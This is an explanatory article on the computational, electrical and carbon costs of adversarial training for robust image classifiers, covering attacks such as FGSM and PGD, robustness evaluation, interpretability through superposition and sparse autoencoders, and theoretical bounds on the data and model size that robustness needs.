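# The Cost of Training Robust and Interpretable Models, and Cheaper Approximations

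## Robustness, interpretability and adversarial training: the basic ideas

Adversarial training trains neural networks to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. At each training step, a program attacks the network's current inputs, and the network learns from the altered versions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The resulting networks are also often easier for people to interpret, though this was not the method's original purpose. The drawback is that the attack multiplies the computation in each training step.

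An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shifted the values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but Google's GoogLeNet classifier changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images,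 Graphs and Text* (2019) have since reprinted the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that networks mostly compute weighted sums, in which many small changes can add up to a large one. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. No single value changes visibly, but the total change is large because there are so many values.

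### Budgets, norms and datasets

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda image with one of a gibbon, so every claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

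Four collections of labelled pictures come up repeatedly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, which makes it harder. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training pictures at much higher resolution, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

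The usual budgets are those that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set for its public leaderboard of robust models. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they are 8/255 (about 0.03) in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for both CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. When a budget is written as "ε = 8", pixel values run from 0 to 255, so it is the same budget as 8/255.

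Results under the two norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. However, an attacker can change a single value by half its full range within the ℓ2 budget but not within the ℓ∞ budget. Both budgets are rough approximations of "a change no person would care about". Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

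### Attacking a model, and training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the worst allowed change to each input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep the loss low under those changes. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

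Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack approximates it. The cheapest serious one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The input gradient, ∇ₓ L, lists how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

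A model with two inputs illustrates the procedure. Suppose it computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂, outputs "yes" when s is positive, and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input (0.6, 0.5), whose correct answer is "yes", scores 0.7, for a probability of 0.67. The input gradient of the loss is (−0.66, 0.33), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.8). The score drops to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the probability drops to 0.45, and the model outputs "no". The direction of the change matters, since lowering both inputs by 0.3 would have left the score at 0.4 and the answer correct.

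Adversarial training updates the weights using the attacked input instead of the original. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights from (2, −1) to roughly (2.16, −0.56). The original input then scores 1.02, and an attacker with the same budget can bring the score no lower than 0.20, which is still a "yes".

Training on random noise would take much less compute, since it needs no gradient, but it doesn't work because the random ups and downs mostly cancel in a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM-attacked digits, while training on FGSM examples brought the error down to 17.9%.

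For a linear model FGSM is exact. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so one full-sized step lands on the worst point in the budget. (It can be devastating, too: a linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under FGSM with ε = 0.25.) In a deep network the gradient can change direction within the budget, and a single long step may miss the worst point by a wide margin. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes K shorter steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

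x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. For the ℓ2 norm, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, step along the gradient, scaled to length α, instead of using its signs, and shrink the perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε. The number in a name such as PGD-7 is the number of steps.

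Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives some theoretical support for training on the points PGD returns. It implies that the gradient at the true worst point is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions fail in practice, because real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst point. The empirical support is stronger. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that gradient methods could reach a much worse point nearby.

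### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

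A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD-7 at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, with the same weights and the same perturbation budget for all three attacks. An undefended network that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues tested in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) scored 95.01% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-20.

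Training can also produce a network that resists only the attack it was trained on. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM generates and had no robustness to PGD. They would have seemed robust if tested with FGSM alone. This is the main reason to test a defence with a stronger attack than the one used in training, and it matters most for methods that use less compute, because they save that compute on the training attack.

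More steps are not always enough. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that scored 79.67% under their version of PGD with the usual loss, but 41.16% with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the network's scores.

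Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one defence fell from 31.4% to zero. The drop was small for standard adversarial training, with a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group going from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is much tighter than the bounds in most earlier papers, so results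 from weaker attacks deserve some suspicion.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The claim that robust networks are easier to interpret can mean at least three different things, and papers don't always keep them apart.

The oldest meaning concerns the input gradient, which FGSM also uses. Drawn as a picture, the gradient is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output. In the two-input model above, the gradient (−0.66, 0.33) correctly shows that the first input counts twice as much as the second. For ordinary image classifiers, the map tends to look like static. Even for the simple model of 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person would not recognise the most damaging perturbation as related to those digits. Gradients are "aligned" when they show structure that a person recognises as belonging to the class. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial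 Perturbations* (2022) lists more readable gradients among the known effects of adversarial training.

A second meaning concerns how the network works internally. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. *Zoom In*, an influential essay on how image classifiers work inside, describes features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that its neurons output. One way to inspect a neuron is to search for the picture that activates it most strongly and see whether a person can recognise anything in it. The picture is often hard to make sense of, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

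The leading explanation of that muddle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. This false signal is called interference. A network can filter it out by ignoring anything up to 0.31, which works well as long as features rarely occur together. But if both neighbours are active at once, the false signals add up to 0.62 and exceed that threshold. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial attacks deliberately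 combine many small interferences that would rarely coincide by chance. If so, robustness and readable features would have a common cause. The evidence is mixed, however. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features a network represents.

To get at overlapping features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that takes a layer's activations, re-describes them using a much longer list of candidate features, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its loss has two parts,

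‖a − a′‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where a is the original activation vector, a′ the rebuilt one and each z the strength of one candidate feature. The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are on at a time, and λ sets the balance. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The tool needs careful handling. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the features are really the network's own.

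The third meaning concerns how the network's parts work together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit roughly as a small subset of a network's components and connections that recovers most of its performance on one task. For a classifier that recognises crocodiles, *Certified Circuits* (2026) suggests a circuit could consist of filters for scales, sharp teeth and a long snout, joined through particular neurons in later layers. A smaller circuit leaves less for a person to understand. Circuit size depends on the search method and on how faithfully the circuit must reproduce the full network's behaviour, so a size reported without a faithfulness level means little.

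A network can improve in one of these senses without improving in another. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) took GPT-2 Small, a small language model, and trained one copy normally and another adversarially. On a task about identifying who receives something in a sentence, the robust copy used 1,196 sparse-autoencoder features and the normal copy used 1,612, a clear gain in the second sense. But the circuits that reproduced 85% of the behaviour needed about 1,000 connections in both copies. The robust copy's circuit was smaller only at stricter levels, such as 90%, where it needed 1,000 connections and the normal copy's needed 4,000.

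All of these gains require generating attacks during training. By Shafahi and colleagues' count, training against a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, and most of that goes to perturbations that the trainer uses only once. Can a model gain the same robustness and interpretability without the extra computation?

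## What robust training costs: computation, time and electricity

How much a more efficient method could save depends on how much computation, time and electricity the standard one uses. The K + 1 count is a decent first estimate, but it is somewhat too high for well-written code and omits several sources of overhead unrelated to K.

### Counting the passes

Ordinary training runs two passes on each batch of images. The forward pass computes the network's answers and the loss, and the backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer to find how each weight should change. PGD adds a forward and backward pass for each of its K steps. Including the pair that updates the weights, each batch therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes instead of one.

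A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication, and a GFLOP is a billion of them. WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network that robustness researchers often train on CIFAR-10, needs about 10.5 GFLOPs for a forward pass on one image. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since each layer has two jobs to do, each roughly as large as the forward pass. It finds the gradient for its own weights, and it hands a gradient on to the layer before it. One image therefore costs 31.5 GFLOPs per training step. Training for 100 epochs, meaning 100 runs through the 50,000 training pictures, shows the network 5 million images:

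ordinary training: 5,000,000 × 31.5 GFLOPs ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

PGD-10 training, by the K + 1 count: 11 × 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

An attack step can take less computation than a training step, although this count treats them as equal. The attack changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients, which are half of the backward pass. An attack step then takes as much computation as two forward passes, compared with three for a training step. Code that computes the unneeded weight gradients anyway loses this saving and uses 11 times the computation of ordinary training.

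Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a FLOP counter on their own ten-step recipe and found that it used 27 forward passes' worth of computation per image. Ordinary training uses about 3, so their recipe costs 9 times as much. It includes a loss called TRADES, which has two parts:

L(θ, x, y) + β · D(f(x), f(x′))

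Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image, f(x′) is the list for the attacked image, and D measures how far apart the two lists are. The first part rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network for changing its answer under attack, and β (5 in these runs) sets the balance. The 27 forward passes break down as follows:

- 20 for the ten attack steps
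- 1 for the clean image's scores, which the attack uses as its reference point
- 2 for running the clean and the attacked image through the network to compute the loss
- 4 for a full backward pass through both images

Without TRADES, the same attack would need 20 + 3 = 23. For the WideResNet example, the totals are:

| Training recipe | Forward passes per image | Multiple of ordinary training | Total FLOPs |
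|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| PGD-10, all gradients computed | 33 | 11 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| PGD-10, input gradients only | 23 | 7.7 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| PGD-10 with TRADES, input gradients only | 27 | 9 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

TRADES adds four forward passes per image, however many steps the attack takes. This increases computation by 17% with a ten-step attack and by 80% with a one-step attack, which otherwise needs only five forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that better code could reuse the clean image's scores and save one of the four passes, lowering these figures to 13% and 60%. Because the extra passes can offset much of the computation saved by using a shorter attack, comparisons of training methods need to use the same loss throughout.

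### Larger networks, more data and repeated runs

The attack is often not the largest item. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a short formula predicts the training cost of their WideResNets:

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images shown during training. The formula was never more than 1% off in over 9,000 observations. It gives a higher count than the familiar rule for language models, 6 · N · D, because the attack multiplies the computation by 9 and because an image network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, using each weight about 145 times per image. For WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights, the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the same as the last row of the table.

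Because N and D are multiplied, computation rises quickly when both grow. The most robust network in the study, WideResNet-94-16, has roughly 365 million weights, judging by the sizes of smaller networks in the same family, and it trained on 500 million images. That is ten times the weights and a hundred times the images of the worked example, so training took about a thousand times the computation, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best-performing models are often very large and come from industrial labs with big computing budgets.

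Five hundred million images is 10,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Bartoldson and colleagues made up the difference with synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate an image by refining random noise step by step. They produced 490 million images with seven generator settings, using between 5 and 20 steps per image. The formula covers only the training loop, so it excludes the computation used to generate these images. That computation is needed only once, because later training runs can reuse the same images.

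Developing a robust model also requires training runs that are never published as final models. Before their main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained preliminary networks to choose the batch size and learning rate for each amount of data. The whole study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² FLOPs, at least seven times what the formula gives for the record network alone. Another group can avoid much of this computation by copying their settings, but may have to search again if it changes the method.

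Evaluating robustness once takes little computation. A 40-step PGD attack on 10,000 test images takes 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for WideResNet-28-10, or 0.6% of the TRADES training run. Repeating it after each of the 100 epochs, to find when robustness peaks, adds 59% to the run's computation. AutoAttack takes considerably more, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling curves to 40-step PGD results and accepted robust accuracies about one percentage point too high.

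Weight averaging takes very little computation compared with an attack on a batch of a thousand images. After each update, the program uses a few operations per weight to set the running average to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights. The averaged copy takes up about 146 megabytes of memory for WideResNet-28-10, at four bytes per weight, and ten times that for the record network.

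Training computation scales with the product of the network's size, the number of forward passes per image, the number of images shown and the number of runs. Generating images, evaluating the model and averaging weights add to the total. Reducing the attack's computation therefore shrinks every run in a hyperparameter search by the same proportion, and it saves the most for people who train the largest networks for longest.

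GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, can share much of it. They can split a batch of images, generate synthetic pictures independently and try different settings side by side. But the attack steps must run in order, because each starts from the point the previous one reached, and the weight updates must run in order too. A ten-step attack therefore delays every update, even on a very large cluster. Sharing the work also doesn't reduce electricity use, since ten GPUs running for an hour use about as much as one GPU running for ten hours.

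### From computation to electricity and carbon

*Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a study of low-precision training, sets out a standard way to turn computing time into electricity:

E = H · P · (1 + α) · PUE

H is the number of GPU-hours and P is the average power one GPU draws. The term α covers the rest of the computer, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) covers cooling and other building overheads. For Nvidia H100 chips in a Barcelona supercomputer, the study uses P = 0.6 kilowatts, α = 30% and PUE = 1.08, which gives 0.84 kWh per GPU-hour.

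If an H100 sustains 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second on the WideResNet example, well below its peak, ordinary training would take 26 minutes and 0.37 kWh. PGD-10 with TRADES would take 3.9 hours and 3.3 kWh, and the record network about 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.3 MWh. These rough estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three, mostly because small networks tend to leave parts of a GPU idle. Training one robust CIFAR-10 network takes very little time and electricity, and the totals become serious only after the other multipliers are applied.

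Carbon emissions are harder to compare than electricity use because they also depend on the local grid. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists two language models of almost the same size, BLOOM and OPT. Training BLOOM used more electricity (433 MWh, against 324 MWh for OPT) but emitted less CO₂ (25 tonnes, against 70), because its grid emits 57 grams per kWh and OPT's emits 231.

A recent carbon figure for work with PGD in the training loop has the same problem. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of data leaks from trained networks, reports GPU emissions of roughly 1,200 kg of CO₂ equivalent. The figure comes from an online calculator and covers the whole project, including networks with other defences. That total would correspond to 2.8 MWh on a grid at 429 grams per kWh, the intensity listed for GPT-3's training, but to 21 MWh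 on BLOOM's grid, so a carbon total alone is a poor measure of how much computation or electricity the training method needs.

### Two attempts to measure the cost directly

In *Towards Sustainable SecureML*, Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024) set out to measure the carbon emissions from making models robust. They describe their work as the first on the carbon footprint of adversarial machine learning, although in *Understanding the Energy vs. Adversarial Robustness Trade-Off in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2021) had already examined the trade-off between energy and robustness.

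Hasan and colleagues used a small convolutional network to classify MNIST digits. They ran it through Google Colab in a South Carolina data centre, on a 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 12.7 GB of memory and no GPU, and estimated the energy use with CodeCarbon, a Python library. They attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one using FGSM and PGD, with perturbations of up to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under PGD with ε = 0.3, the ordinary network classified 1% of digits correctly and the adversarially trained one 87%.

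To relate this gain to carbon, they propose a Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index:

RCTI = | ΔC / ΔR |

The index is ΔC/ΔR, where ΔC is the relative change in emissions from the ordinary network to the robust one and ΔR is the relative change in accuracy under attack. Values above 1 are called "eco-costly" and values below 1 "eco-efficient". Under FGSM with ε = 0.1, emissions rose by 43% and accuracy rose from 83.70% to 95.06%, a relative gain of 13.6%, so the index is 3.16. With ε = 0.3, emissions rose by a similar 45%, but the index drops to 0.019 because the ordinary network's accuracy was only 3.51%, which makes the robust network's 86.88% a relative gain of 2,375%.

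The index therefore depends mostly on how badly the undefended network fails, and very little on the resources the defence uses. Under PGD with ε = 0.4, the undefended network has zero accuracy, so the formula divides by zero and the robust network falls into the worst category, "eco-critical".

A more basic problem is that the energy figures may not measure the cost of training at all. Hasan and colleagues conclude that larger perturbations raise that cost, but the running time also rises for the ordinary network, which never trains on attacked images. It goes from 25.6 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 42.0, 58.3, 75.0 and 91.7 seconds at ε = 0.5. FGSM does the same arithmetic at every ε, so a steady rise of about 16.5 seconds per step looks like the result of a timer that kept running from one test to the next. If so, the figures record accumulated time for attacking and testing.

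The energy figures also seem to be estimates rather than meter readings. Dividing the processor's energy by the running time gives about 42.5 watts for nearly every run, which suggests that the software multiplied the time by a fixed power. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* (2026) warns that hardware power ratings give only rough estimates, because actual consumption depends on the workload and on how efficiently the software uses the machine. The published emissions also have a unit problem. They are given in grams, which would imply a grid that emits about 0.3 grams per kWh, while kilograms would imply a believable 285 grams per kWh.

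The same group's follow-up, *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning*, is more useful because it reports training separately. Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj again trained MNIST networks on a Colab machine without a GPU, this time one ordinary network and ten that learned from FGSM examples with perturbation budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 0.9. Ordinary training used 0.0055 kWh. Each adversarial run used between 0.0177 and 0.0182 kWh, about 3.2 times as much, with no upward trend as ε grew. This is consistent with FGSM, which does the same amount of computation for any ε, and contradicts the earlier conclusion about larger perturbations.

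A factor of 3.2 is still higher than the factor of 2 expected for a one-step attack from the K + 1 count. One possible reason is that the program trained on both the clean and the attacked copy of each image, which would raise the expected factor to between 2.7 and 3.

In the best case, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.49 rose from 27.9% to 90.3% for 0.0123 kWh of extra electricity. This gain is almost certainly not real robustness. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of a digit the same mid-grey, leaving nothing to recognise, and the earlier study's robust network scored zero against PGD at that ε. The follow-up tested only with FGSM, the attack used in training, so it would have missed such a failure.

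The follow-up also puts a price on robustness, which it calls the cost per unit of robustness change:

CRC = (C − C_base) / (P − P_base) × SCC

C is the robust network's emissions, P is its accuracy, and the subscript marks the ordinary network. SCC is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the long-term economic damage from a tonne of CO₂, here $340. If the emissions are again in kilograms, the extra 3.5 grams of CO₂ from training cost about 0.12 cents. Dividing that by the 62-point gain in accuracy under attack gives roughly 0.2 cents per 100 points.

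The published costs look very different because they multiply the earlier index by the carbon price and use clean accuracy for the training phase. Clean accuracy barely differs between the networks, so the index divides by a very small number. The network trained with ε = 0.2 scored 0.02 percentage points above the ordinary one, which gives an index of 10,846 and a cost of $3.69. For networks with slightly lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one, the cost is negative. The kilowatt-hours are more useful than either index for anyone using these studies.

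The kilowatt-hour figures are for a tiny network on one type of processor. The ratio of 3.2 might carry over to other hardware, since it comes mostly from the number of passes, but the absolute figures will not. The carbon figures are even less transferable. They work out to about 290 grams per kWh in the follow-up's training phase and about 140 in its attack phase, presumably because Colab assigned machines in different places. If so, running the training where the attacks ran would have roughly halved its emissions with no change to the method.

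### Cheaper hardware and the attacker's advantage

Charles Meyers approaches cost from another direction in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Umeå University that happens to share its title with the textbook. He borrows survival analysis from medicine and engineering, where it estimates how long a patient or a machine part will last. In his work, the survival time is how long a network holds out under attack. One version of the model is

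log(T) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

where T is the survival time and each x is a property of the training run, such as the learning rate, the network's depth or the type of hardware. Because the left side is a logarithm, each coefficient acts as a multiplier on T. If β₁ is 0.69, for example, raising x₁ by one unit doubles the expected survival time.

*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to networks trained on different hardware. According to the thesis, cheap hardware that works with low-precision numbers can improve robustness without a loss of accuracy. That would help anyone on a small budget, but it wouldn't change the ratio between the costs of adversarial and ordinary training, because cheaper hardware lowers the price of every pass in both. Survival time, like robust accuracy,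 depends on which attacks the tester chose.

Meyers also proposes a score in the thesis, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, that predicts whether a type of network will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early. If its predictions hold up, the score could save computation more directly by reducing the number of full training runs in a search, which is one of the factors multiplied to get the total computation.

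According to the thesis, attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders. In the WideResNet example, a ten-step attack on one picture takes 20 forward passes, or 210 GFLOPs. The defender's training run, which must finish before the first attack, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, almost seven million times as much.

### Training costs and a lifetime of use

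A network is trained once and may then classify images for years. During that use, a robust network needs no more time or electricity than an ordinary one of the same size, because adversarial training changes the values of the weights and not the number of operations. This is consistent with the follow-up by Hasan and colleagues, where the attack phase used 0.0000535 kWh for the ordinary network and 0.0000539 kWh for the one trained with ε = 0.5.

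In the WideResNet example, PGD-10 with TRADES takes 24 more forward passes per training image than ordinary training, or 120 million more over 5 million images. Classifying a picture takes one forward pass, so a service that labels a million pictures a day would use as much computation on predictions within four months as it had used to make the network robust. For a research model that only classifies a test set a few times, training accounts for nearly all the computation.

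For heavily used networks, size therefore matters more than the attack used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights to 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point above the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Both used the same amount of training computation, but the smaller network needs less than a third of the computation per prediction. According to their fitted curves, a network half the most training-efficient size can also reach the same expected loss by training on more images, which takes about 10% more training computation. The computation saved on predictions offsets this increase once the network has classified between five and six images for every image in the original training plan, or about 27 million images if the plan had 5 million.

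## Theorems on how much data and model size robustness needs

The resource requirements described so far come from one method, adversarial training with PGD. A better method might avoid them, though some could be inherent in the problem and therefore unavoidable. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorists have proved results about the first three, each for an idealised kind of data.

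### Training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem with two classes and inputs of d values each. Each input is an unknown vector θ for the first class, or −θ for the second, plus Gaussian noise. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise in each value has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

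One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the example (with its sign flipped if it comes from the second class) as the weights w of a linear classifier, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. Each weight is mostly noise, but when w·x is summed over thousands of entries, the noise largely cancels and the small correct parts add up. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift w·x towards the wrong sign by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum because every term is positive.

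Suppose d is 10,000, the entries of θ are all +1 or −1, and σ is 6. With one training example, scores for the first class average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.3% of inputs. The absolute values of the weights add up to roughly 48,500, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower every score by about 24,300, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging 16 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 6 to 1.5. The attacker can then lower scores by only about 7,300, and the robust error falls to about 0.6%.

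In general, averaging n examples works once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever model it uses. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is nearly the error of random guessing.

In the proof, θ is chosen at random. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z, and given those examples, new inputs from the two classes are scattered around z and −z. If every entry of z is smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from inputs in the first class and add it to inputs in the second. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. With few examples and a lot of noise, z stays close enough to zero for the attacker to do this.

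For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55, but this is not an estimate of how much more data CIFAR-10 needs, because the theorem has unspecified constants and an artificial noise level. The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every input value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even for robust accuracy. A similar thresholding step reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues add that an algorithm with built-in knowledge about images could avoid the bound, since it needn't work for every possible θ.

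The amount of extra data needed also has an upper bound. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that if a robust classifier exists among a set of candidates no larger than exponential in d, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find a good one. But their procedure compares all the candidates, which could take exponential time.

### Parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. A small L gives robustness, because a perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most L·ε. For n training examples with d values each and a model with p parameters, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

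L ≥ c · √(n·d / p)

for every model that fits the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow. The factor c depends on how much more closely. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them with a constant L takes about n·d.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the parameters stay within reasonable bounds. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians, have this property.

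The proof is a counting argument. If the labels are random values of +1 and −1, the chance that one fixed function matches all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²), because the function is almost constant. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. The bound is close to the best possible, because a function that stores every training example and puts a smooth bump at each one needs only n·(d + 1) parameters.

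For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million parameters. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters and the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues has about 365 million, so a network with n·d parameters is within the range researchers already use. Under the training-cost formula from the previous section, it would need 4.2 times the computation of WideResNet-28-10 for the same number of images.

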